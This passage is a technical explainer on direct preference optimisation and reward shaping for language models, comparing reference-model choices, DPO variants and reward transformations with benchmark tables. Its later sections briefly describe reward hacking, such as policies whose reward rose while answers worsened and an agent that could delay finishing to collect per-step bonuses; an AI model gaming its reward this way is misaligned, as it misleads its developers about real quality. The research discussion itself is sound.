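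Higher ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee better responses. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to a baseline's. Both rose early in training, but as the policy's weights moved further from the reference's, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The researchers suspect that widening the margins too far damages the policy's ability to write good text, which comes mostly from pretraining.

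### Can the optimum itself be wrong?

Longer training wouldn't correct every pessimistic pair, even with accurate preference data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that the RLHF optimum ranks a pair correctly only if

m_ref > −[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] / β

For a 70/30 preference and β = 1, DPO's optimal policy ranks the preferred response higher only if the rejected one is less than about 2.3 times likelier under the reference. With β = 0.1, the limit rises to about 4,800 times, but 13 extra tokens in the preferred response, with a probability of 0.5 each, are enough to exceed it.

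Z(x) cancels whichever response π* favours, and Chen and colleagues derive the same optimum for DPO and RLHF without this condition. The algebra therefore does not require Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods pursue different objectives when the condition fails. If the data give accurate preference proportions, both methods share a target that can still rank responses in the wrong order. If each pair has only one verdict, DPO keeps pushing past that target, with progressively weaker updates.

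Yang and colleagues add constraints to the RLHF objective so that its optimum favours the preferred responses. This corrects the order of the responses directly, but it departs from the original balance between reward and reference.

### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues propose a smaller change, called Hybrid-DPO or HyPO. It replaces the reference margin in the loss with

max(0, m_ref)

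If the reference ranks the pair correctly, HyPO is identical to DPO. If the pair is pessimistic, HyPO treats the reference as neutral, which turns the middle column of the table above into the right-hand one. Pessimistic pairs therefore get more weight from the first step, and the weight falls to 0.5 only when the policy assigns both responses equal probability.

Clipping also changes which policy minimizes the loss. Suppose the data for the 70/30 example contain separate verdicts from many people. With β = 1 and a reference that gives B 10%, the average loss is now lowest when the policy gives B about 60%, compared with 21% under DPO. If the reference gives B 90%, clipping affects only the verdicts for A, and B's share falls from 95% to 93%.

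Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, changing only the clipping between runs and keeping the starting SFT model, reference and settings the same. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which has GPT-4 compare each response with one GPT-4 wrote and adjusts the score for length.

| Method | Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% |
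| DPO plus fine-tuning on preferred responses | 56.3% | 26.1% |
| HyPO | 60.4% | 28.8% |

The middle row shows DPO with an added loss term that rewards high probability for the preferred response, using the best of five weights. This term helped less than clipping, so HyPO's gain doesn't come simply from making preferred responses more likely. HyPO added almost no training time, but the trained model still ranked about four in ten held-out pairs incorrectly.

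The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that combines clipping with a stronger reference and a fixed margin of 10 that the policy has to exceed. That version raised the Llama-3-8B win rate to 34.7%, so clipping accounts for less than half of the gain. It also did worse than DPO on school mathematics, scoring 49.7% against 54.7% with the base Llama-3-8B and 70.3% against 73.5% with the instruction-tuned one.

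*FocalPO* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. Because DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, FocalPO gives them less weight and focuses on pairs the model already ranks correctly. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, it reached a 27.2% win rate on the same model, not far below HyPO with clipping alone. Both approaches beat DPO, so a better win rate doesn't by itself show that neglected pessimistic pairs were the problem.

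HyPO is riskier than DPO when the labels are wrong. If a labeler picked the worse response, a good reference gives it a lower probability than the better one, so the pair looks pessimistic. DPO soon reduces the pair's weight, which limits the damage. HyPO ignores the reference's preference on this pair and keeps pushing the policy towards the worse response. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this could amplify severe label noise.

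Such pairs may be common. Labelers in the OpenAI projects described earlier agreed only about 70% of the time, and Chen and colleagues found that pairs that were harder for DPO to learn tended to have more ambiguous labels. Clipping therefore makes most sense when labels are reliable, because a negative margin is then more likely to be the reference model's error.

### When another model wrote the responses

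The usual DPO reference may not have generated the responses in the preference pairs, because developers often reuse public datasets. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. Developers can't get the probabilities that a proprietary model assigned to its responses, so they can't use the true source as the reference.

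The derivation of the loss holds whichever model wrote the responses, but their source determines which comparisons the policy learns from. A real network can't represent every possible reward, so DPO has to trade off how well it fits different pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that this trade-off weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. Responses from a different source change those frequencies and can change the policy, even if human preferences and the reference stay the same. The resulting policy can reverse a preference or earn a lower average reward than the model it started from.

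The loss also doesn't penalize a policy for giving probability to responses outside the data. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate this with three possible responses. The reference gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero. The data contain only one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 reaches the lowest possible DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities. RLHF rules this policy out because its KL penalty covers everything the policy produces and would be infinite for the third response.

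This shows what the loss permits, but training may not produce it. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO did raise the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. Lambert describes a related effect in language models, where DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be worse than either.

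According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), DPO is guaranteed to converge to the best policy only if its data cover the responses of every candidate policy, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's responses. One method in the survey, which shares the name HyPO with another method, keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy.

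Barla and colleagues instead train several policies on separate parts of the data. They score each response by the lowest probability any of these policies assigns it, after an adjustment that makes the policies comparable. Responses on which the policies disagree become less likely, much as in Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator. The method improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and doesn't require knowing which model wrote the data.

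### Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first

Rafailov and colleagues' stand-in reference, described earlier, is one remedy for this mismatch. They used one for Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues, whose responses came from an unknown model. It was a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, which was also the starting policy. Of the computationally efficient methods they compared, only DPO produced responses that GPT-4 favoured over the dataset's preferred ones.

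The remedy adapts the reference to the dataset's style and subject matter, but the match is imperfect because the unknown source produced both the preferred and rejected responses, while the reference is trained only on the preferred ones. The remedy also does little about pessimistic pairs. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on preferred responses, ranking accuracy did not increase significantly, which they attribute to the lack of information about how the two responses compare.

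Xu and colleagues tested a similar remedy on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They took a Llama-2-7B model already fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and fine-tuned it further on SafeRLHF's safe responses. Separate models scored the results, rating helpfulness relative to a published safety-trained model.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
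|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Further fine-tuning raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a better match between the reference and the data. But the fine-tuning also changed the starting policy, and training on safe responses can make a model safer even without DPO. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe also raised the rate, from 71.8% to 80.8%.

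The four-round version deals with the mismatch more directly. The model generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and the latest policy becomes the next reference. This made DPO as safe as PPO, but its responses were still much less helpful, so a mismatch with the original data can't fully explain PPO's advantage.

The gap was wider in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, it solved none and wrote mostly meaningless code. After repeated DPO on newly generated programs, it solved 3.2%, still far below the SFT model.

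PPO's lead also depended on careful tuning. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, the same model solved 38.6% after SFT but only 18.0% after basic PPO. It reached 44.4% when Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages, enlarged the batches and replaced the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy.

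## What happens when DPO gets a different reference, or none?

DPO needs only the total log-probability that the reference gives each response, so any language model can serve as the reference, even one with a different tokenizer. Liu, Liu and Cohan tested this most directly in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two SFT models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B (from the Llama 2 family), on UltraFeedback and scored the results by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

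### How closely to follow the usual reference

They began with the standard arrangement, in which each policy's reference is a copy of its starting point, and varied β.

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate text |

Earlier DPO versions of both models used β = 0.1, which was too strict. But the best value is close to the point where training fails. Mistral ranked more validation pairs correctly at β = 0.005 than at 0.01 (70.4% versus 60.5%), but it wrote worse responses.

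The damage seems to come from a small number of tokens. As β fell, a few tokens became thousands of times less likely than under the reference, while most changed little. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most probability, so responses grew longer. DPO compares whole responses, which allows extreme changes to single tokens.

### Swapping in a stronger model

Liu, Liu and Cohan then tried two stronger references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On the same benchmark, these models score 20.55 and 34.40 themselves.

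| Reference | Mistral-7B after DPO | Best β | Tulu-2-7B after DPO | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the starting policy | 16.25 | 0.01 | 10.46 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 1 | 7.85 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 0.01 | 11.17 | 1 |

The Mistral reference greatly improved the Mistral policy but left Tulu worse than before DPO, and Tulu produced degenerate text when β was 0.1 or lower. The much stronger Llama reference gave Tulu its best score but helped Mistral slightly less than Mistral's own copy did. Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the policy, which probably requires a similar architecture or pretraining data.

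The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from four swaps on one benchmark and the best β was chosen using the same benchmark scores. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for most of its scores on this benchmark. The two swaps involving Llama changed the result by 0.7 and 0.9 points, so those changes could easily be noise. That leaves one reference that clearly helped one policy and clearly hurt another. Llama-3-70B is also an odd example of a compatible model for Tulu, since it has ten times as many parameters and a different tokeniser.

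### Compatibility or distillation?

The large values of β suggest another explanation. If the data reflect the true preference proportions, DPO's optimal policy margin is the reference margin plus the reward gap divided by β. For a 70/30 preference, the added term is 85 at β = 0.01 but only 0.85 at β = 1. A large β therefore keeps the policy near its starting point when the reference is a copy of the starting policy, but when the reference is another model, it moves the policy to that model's margins and the labels add little. With only one label per pair, as in UltraFeedback, the reference margin works more like a minimum. Either way, the policy learns to rank responses as the reference does, which is a form of distillation.

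The Mistral scores fit this account. The trained policy scored 20.25, just below the reference's 20.55. Even with β = 10, where a 70/30 preference raises the target margin only 0.085 above the reference's, the policy scored 18.74.

Distillation alone can't explain the gains, because Llama-3-70B would then have produced the largest ones. Perhaps a 7-billion-parameter policy can't reproduce the margins of a model so different from it, in which case compatibility matters because it makes distillation easier. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the reference's own responses, without preference labels, would help distinguish the two explanations, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

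In a more informative run, Liu, Liu and Cohan started again from the original SFT model and used the Mistral policy they had already trained with DPO, which scored 16.24, as the reference. The best result was 16.75, again with β = 1. This reference added no outside knowledge, and the gain over it was small.

### Training twice from the same start

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, built a method around the same procedure:

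1. Train the SFT model on the preference pairs, with DPO or with SimPO, a method that needs no reference.
2. Make the trained model the reference.
3. Return to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same pairs.

This approach returns to the original model, whereas the policy carries on from its current state after the resets used in online reinforcement learning.

Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit to how Pre-DPO weights each pair. DPO usually starts every pair at a weight of 0.5, but in Pre-DPO the starting weight depends on what the first run learned. If β is 0.05, a pair whose margin rose by 40 in the first run starts the second with a weight of σ(2), or 0.88, while a pair whose margin fell by 20 starts with σ(−1), or 0.27. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs the model can learn and less to pairs that conflict with the rest, in some cases perhaps because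 their labels are wrong. HyPO does nearly the opposite, giving extra weight to pairs that the reference misranks.

The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates. Pan and colleagues searched for good settings for every method.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base with SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
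| Qwen2.5-7B, base with SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The second run beat its own reference in all eight cases, by 2.5 points on average, so it did more than copy that reference. Extra training doesn't explain the gain. With the same amount of computation, two passes of ordinary DPO over the data brought the Llama models to 11.0 and 35.2, while Pre-DPO brought them to 12.5 and 39.3.

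Pan and colleagues also split UltraFeedback in half and trained a reference on each half. On the first half, the score rose from 11.6 with standard DPO to 13.9 with the reference trained on that half, and to 12.9 with the other. On the second half, the scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8, in the same order, which is no real change. A reference that has seen the pairs may be somewhat better, but how much Pre-DPO helps seems to vary with the data.

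The best β was again usually larger than for standard DPO, rising from 0.005 to 0.2 for the Qwen base model. Yuan and colleagues found that a similar reference helped in their own method. When they replaced a SimPO-trained reference with the ordinary one, Llama-3-8B's win rate fell from 34.7% to 29.3%.

### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues change the reference within a single run, using a method called trust region DPO (TR-DPO). The hard version copies the policy into the reference after a fixed number of steps. The soft version blends a share α of the policy's weights into the reference at every step, which makes the reference a moving average, as in WARP. Unlike the online methods, TR-DPO uses stored responses, so the policy never gets feedback on responses it generates.

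TR-DPO is meant to counter DPO's tendency to shift probability from both responses in a pair to text outside the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this shift is hard to reverse because the weights on the pairs have already shrunk. Copying the policy into the reference returns every weight to 0.5. In a small simulation, standard DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO moved it to the preferred sequences.

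The Pythia experiments used α = 0.6. With this value and an update at every step, the reference trails the policy by less than one step, so all weights stay close to 0.5 throughout training. Pan and colleagues object that frequent updates remove the uneven weighting, which they consider the reference's main use.

In practice the soft version often worked, though less reliably than the hard one. GPT-4 judged TR-DPO against DPO on dialogue and summarisation for three sizes of Pythia, and TR-DPO won more often than it lost in 8 of 12 comparisons. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, TR-DPO lost to DPO on both tasks when it used soft updates, but won on both with a hard update every 512 steps.

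On AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B rose from 18.2 with DPO to 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from the SimPO paper instead of training that model themselves, which makes the size of the gain uncertain. Yuan and colleagues later trained both methods with a small search over settings:

| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base with SFT | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 |
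| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, base with SFT | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 |

The advantage over DPO held for all four models, but it ranged from 1.4 to 7.5 points.

TR-DPO policies move further from the SFT model than DPO policies do. At the same KL divergence from that model, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO responses higher, and their quality kept improving at distances where DPO's had begun to fall. Moving further is useful if the SFT model is merely a starting point. But TR-DPO, like resets in reinforcement learning, removes the limit on total drift, which is a risk if developers rely on the SFT model for safe behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to use TR-DPO in TRL, an open-source training library, and update the reference model at chosen intervals.

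### Several references at once

If one outside model can help, several might help more. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, start from an RLHF objective with a KL penalty towards each reference. The optimum of that objective depends on the geometric mean of the references' probabilities. They optimise a simpler lower bound, which leads to the harmonic mean. For K equally weighted references that give a response probabilities p₁ to p_K, the combined reference is

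K / (1/p₁ + … + 1/p_K)

If two reference models assign a response probabilities of 0.10 and 0.60, the geometric mean is 0.24 and the harmonic mean is 0.17. The harmonic mean is therefore closer to the lower probability than the geometric mean is.

MRPO uses several reference models instead of one. Models from different families can assign the same response log-probabilities that differ by hundreds, so MRPO clips the other references' log-probabilities to within a certain fraction of the first reference's. The first reference is also the starting policy. For example, if the fraction is 0.1 and the first reference assigns a response a log-probability of −200, the others are clipped to between −220 and −180.

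A test of this clipping also provides evidence about compatibility. The policy was a Llama 2 model, and the second reference was either another Llama model or one based on Mistral. The table shows accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

| Training | Second reference from the same family | From a different family |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with one reference | 54% | 54% |
| Two references, no clipping | 51% | 45% |
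| Two references, clipping limit of 0.1 | 56% | 61% |

Without clipping, the unrelated model did more harm than the closely related one, as Liu, Liu and Cohan would expect, but it helped more when clipping was used. Some incompatibility may therefore be a mismatch in the size of the log-probabilities, which is easy to correct. An unrelated model may also provide information that a closely related one doesn't.

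However, these accuracies come from the implicit reward, which is calculated using the references, so a strong second reference can change the score even if the policy has learned nothing from it. Benchmarks that test the policy's own answers show a smaller effect. With three references, MRPO beat DPO by about one point on average across six tests of mathematics, knowledge and common sense.

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) measured the policy's own ranking accuracy and got a much less favourable result. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the seven references came from five model families and ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On SafeRLHF, six of the seven references, each used alone in DPO, beat every method that combined all seven. On UltraFeedback, only one combination beat the single references,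 by a margin that could be noise. The original MRPO broke down there within five batches because of numerical errors.

One cause was that MRPO gives more weight to references with a large gap between the two responses, whichever response they favour. Phi-3-Medium, the seventh reference, was the most confident and the most often wrong. Two of the new weighting schemes that Wu and Echarghaoui tried also gave more weight to references with large gaps, and Phi-3 dominated both.

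The choice among the other six references made little difference, and a copy of the small policy did about as well as models many times its size. Wu and Echarghaoui infer that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent and that nearly all the learning comes from the preference pairs. This seems to conflict with the four points the Mistral policy gained from a new reference, but the two studies measured different things, and better ranking often doesn't bring better responses. Wu and Echarghaoui also trained on only 5,000 pairs, divided each log-ratio by the length of the response and did not fully tune β.

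### Removing the reference from the loss

If the reference gives every possible response the same probability, its margin is zero on every pair and the DPO loss becomes

−log σ(β × m)

Deleting the reference from the DPO formula is the same as making it uniform over whole responses. A reference that picked each token uniformly at random would not be equivalent, because it would give longer responses lower probability.

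The KL penalty then turns into a reward for variety. With N possible responses and H(π) for the policy's entropy,

KL(π || uniform) = log N − H(π)

Since log N is constant, maximising the reward minus β × KL is the same as maximising the reward plus β × H(π). Liu, Liu and Cohan prove that the loss without a reference corresponds to this objective. At the optimum, each response has a probability proportional to exp(r/β). With β = 1, this objective is the preference-matching one that Xiao and colleagues found too weak to keep a model's output in natural English.

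To isolate the effect of the reference, Liu, Liu and Cohan compared this loss with standard DPO on Mistral-7B, tuning β for each. They also tested a version whose reference is the SFT model's probability for the response without the prompt. By Bayes' rule, its log-ratio measures how well the response predicts the prompt, so a response that would suit any question gets a low score.

| Reference | AlpacaEval score | Pairs the policy ranks correctly | Average length | Best β |
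|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| SFT model without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |
| None | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |

The policy trained without a reference ranked the most pairs correctly but wrote the worst responses, which were twice as long. It pushed the probability of ending a response to greater extremes than DPO did, and these changes depended less on whether the response was good or bad.

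Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that this loss needs a large β because the added entropy prevents degeneration. A large β also makes a pair stop affecting training almost as soon as its ranking is correct. With β = 100, a margin of 0.1 cuts the pair's weight to about 0.00005, so training never widens the margin much further. All three versions still improved on the SFT model's score of 7.57, but the comparison covers only one model and one benchmark.

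### What SimPO and ORPO use instead

Published methods without a reference model restrain the policy in some other way. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, SLiC-HF, which stops widening the policy's margin between preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a fixed size. SLiC-HF also uses supervised training on good responses.

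ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also adds supervised training on the preferred responses. Its preference term compares the odds of the two responses, π/(1 − π), where π is a response's typical probability per token. If π is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.25 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 1/3, and their log-ratio is 1.10. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the supervised term keeps the policy close to the dataset. The preferred responses therefore serve the purpose of the reference, which works well only if they are worth imitating.

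*SimPO* (2024) replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token. For a scale factor s and a target γ, the loss is

−log σ(s × [log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻|x) / |y⁻|] − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens. Suppose the averages are −1.0 for the preferred response and −1.2 for the rejected one, with s = 2.5 and γ = 1.2. The scaled lead is 0.5, which is 0.7 short of the target, so the pair still has a weight of σ(0.7), or 0.67. The weight falls to 0.5 when the lead reaches 0.48 per token. No pair can be pessimistic in the earlier sense, and a better answer isn't at a disadvantage because it is longer.

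SimPO therefore differs from DPO in three ways: it has no reference, averages over length and sets a target. The averaging may matter most. CPO also has no reference, but it adds a supervised term and doesn't average over length. On all four models in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, SimPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate than DPO, and CPO had a lower one.

Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern. SimPO clearly beat DPO on their two base models, which were trained on pairs where the shorter response was on average 46.5% shorter than the longer one. DPO was slightly ahead on the two instruction-tuned models, whose training pairs had average differences of 22% to 30%. They also warn that SimPO is more likely to make a model forget what it knew because it has no reference.

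Researchers have also removed the reference when training multimodal models. Yuan and colleagues cite MaPO, a 2024 method that does this to avoid a mismatch.

### Comparisons with equal tuning

Many claims that one of these methods beats DPO depend on how well the researchers tuned DPO. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval, while Zephyr, a published DPO model trained with β = 0.1, scored 13.42. Liu, Liu and Cohan ran DPO from the same Mistral SFT model as Zephyr but with β = 0.01, and scored 16.25, higher than ORPO. *SimPO* also reports that many variants of DPO have no clear advantage over the original.

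Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), who also developed TR-DPO, examined this more systematically in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They put DPO, SimPO, ORPO and several other methods through the same two stages, SFT followed by preference training. For each method, they tried four learning rates and at least six values of β or the corresponding scale factor. Their main tests used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on summarisation and general instructions. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse.

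Losses that compare the two responses in a pair did better than losses that score each one separately, with or without a reference, and this difference mattered more than whether the loss used a reference. ORPO also improved when it started from an SFT model and gained an adjustable scale, although it was designed to work without either. A policy trained with no reference in its loss still depends on the model it starts from.

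Tuning doesn't account for every difference. Yuan and colleagues tried only 0.01 and 0.1 for β in DPO, while Pan and colleagues found that 0.005 was best for both of their base models, so Yuan and colleagues' comparison may understate DPO's performance. But Pan and colleagues searched seven values of β and several learning rates, and SimPO still led DPO by 34.7 to 24.8 on the Qwen base model. DPO reached 37.2 when it used the SimPO-trained model as its reference.

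## How does a reference set the scale of a reward?

Preference data don't determine which reward should count as zero or how large one unit of reward should be. Developers often set both by scoring responses from a reference model. The reference then affects training through those responses, even when there is no KL penalty.

### Shifts, scales and curves

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding a prompt-specific constant C(x) to the scores does not change any predicted preference.

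The KL-regularised optimum doesn't change either, because

exp([r(x, y) + C(x)]/β) = exp(C(x)/β) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The first factor is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. But multiplying every reward by k changes the optimum in the same way as dividing β by k.

A nonlinear transformation changes the target and makes it depend on the arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores. Suppose two responses score 1 and 3, and the policy trains on σ(score). The transformed scores differ by 0.22, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 9. If the reward model had scored both responses 4 points higher, the difference would be 0.006 and the odds would rise by only 6%, although the predicted preference is the same.

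Early RLHF projects only shifted and scaled the reward. Ouyang and colleagues shifted it, which can't affect the optimal policy, but Ziegler and colleagues scaled it to have variance 1 on samples from the reference, which can change the optimal policy. If the original standard deviation was 2, this scaling divides the reward by 2, which has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient β.

A model other than the one in the KL penalty can set the reward's zero point. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, which again leaves the zero point undetermined in each situation. The paper sets it by fixing the average reward that a separate "anchor policy" would get in that situation.

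### When a shift still matters

Shifting the rewards can make training updates much less noisy, because they are estimated from samples. Suppose a policy gives two responses equal probability, and they score 10 and 11. A basic policy-gradient step changes the log-odds of the better response in proportion to +5.5 if the policy samples that response and −5 if it samples the other. The average is 0.25, which favors the better response, but single steps are about 20 times larger. Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards makes every step exactly 0.25. PPO already gets much of this benefit from its critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward.

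A shift also matters if the program clips rewards. With a ceiling of 5, scores of 6 and 8 become identical, but if the program first subtracts 4, they remain 2 points apart. A shift can also matter when the program combines rewards. If it takes the lower of a helpfulness score and a safety score, shifting one of them can change which is lower, whereas constants cancel in a plain sum.

Adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt is harmless only because a chatbot can't choose its prompts. An agent's actions affect which situations it reaches, so a bonus attached to a situation can change what it does. For example, an extra point per step could encourage it to delay finishing.

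### Subtracting a baseline response

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set a separate zero point for the reward on each prompt. Before training, they sampled up to five responses per prompt from the SFT model and averaged their scores. During PPO, they subtracted this average from the score of the policy's response.

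With Llama 7B, a separate reward model scored the resulting policy higher than ordinary PPO in 54.4% of comparisons on general dialogue, 51.8% on safety prompts and at least 74% on summaries. With Mistral-7B, attempts to elicit dangerous answers succeeded 4.3% of the time on average, down from 11.6%, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, barely changed (6.88 to 6.90). The reward rose most on prompts where the SFT model had scored poorly.

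The subtraction can't have changed the optimum, but a second step may explain these gains. Shen and colleagues also multiplied the result by the running average of the original reward divided by the running average of the contrastive reward. If these averages are 3 and 0.5, the multiplier is 6, which has the same effect as dividing β by 6. Adding 10 to every original score would raise the multiplier to 26, so the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale affects training again.

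They also argue that the subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. If the reward model accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, the expected difference in reward between a good and a bad answer shrinks from 1 to 0.7. But this difference shrinks by the same factor without the subtraction. Wang and colleagues found that centring by itself made no difference to PPO.

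### A reward that levels off

Wang and colleagues use the reference score inside a nonlinear transformation. They call a response good if a labeler would prefer it to a reference response with score r_ref(x). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this has probability σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), so any constant C(x) added to both scores cancels.

With β = 1, they want the policy to match the SFT model's distribution over good responses. By Bayes' rule, this target is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)). RLHF multiplies π_ref by the exponential of the reward, so the reward that produces this target is

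log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Well below the reference score, this reward rises almost one point for every point of the original, but above that score it levels off towards zero. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At β = 1, the original reward multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by ten, while the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01.

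For helpfulness, the reference score r_ref(x) was the estimated 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, refusals such as "I can't answer that" served as the reference. A reference score that is too high leaves the reward almost linear, and one that is too low makes the policy stop improving too early.

In experiments with small PaLM 2 models trained at many values of β, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the original at every KL divergence from the SFT model. The policies also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models scored too highly. Using the log-sigmoid with the same zero for every prompt gave worse results than ordinary PPO.

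The transformation also helps combine rewards. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Both responses get the same total when their original scores are added. Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores instead is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. This treats the two judgements as independent given the prompt and response.

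### Preference As Reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop the logarithm and use σ(r − r_ref) directly, averaged over one or more reference responses. They call this Preference As Reward (PAR), because it is the reward model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer the policy's response to the reference. This reward lies between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where the policy starts, and flattens as the policy improves.

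Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO on UltraFeedback, and each resulting policy was compared with the SFT model on AlpacaEval using a length-adjusted win rate. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the SFT model.

| Reward given to PPO | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid around the 85th percentile | 47.6% |
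| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

With the original score, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. In another run without reward shaping, a policy asked to compare the cost of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas praised Caribbean beaches at length. PAR's win rate stayed steady in a second pass over the data, while the minimum–maximum method's fell.

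The reference mattered, but a single reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. A sigmoid without any centring did much worse.

The table probably overstates PAR's advantage. Near zero, the sigmoid shrinks differences in reward to about a quarter of their size, which has the same effect as multiplying β by four. Fu and colleagues used the same β (0.005) for every method, and found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved ordinary PPO. The table also compares policies after a full pass over the data, and they say that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run.

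The upper limit's effect on the optimal policy can't explain much of PAR's benefit either, because at β = 0.005, a reward between 0 and 1 can still multiply a response's odds by e²⁰⁰. Fu and colleagues think the benefit comes mostly from the critic, which learns poorly from very large rewards. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO's final win rate on Llama3.1-8B was about 62% with PAR and 52% without it, but on Qwen3-4B it was 81% with PAR and 84% without.

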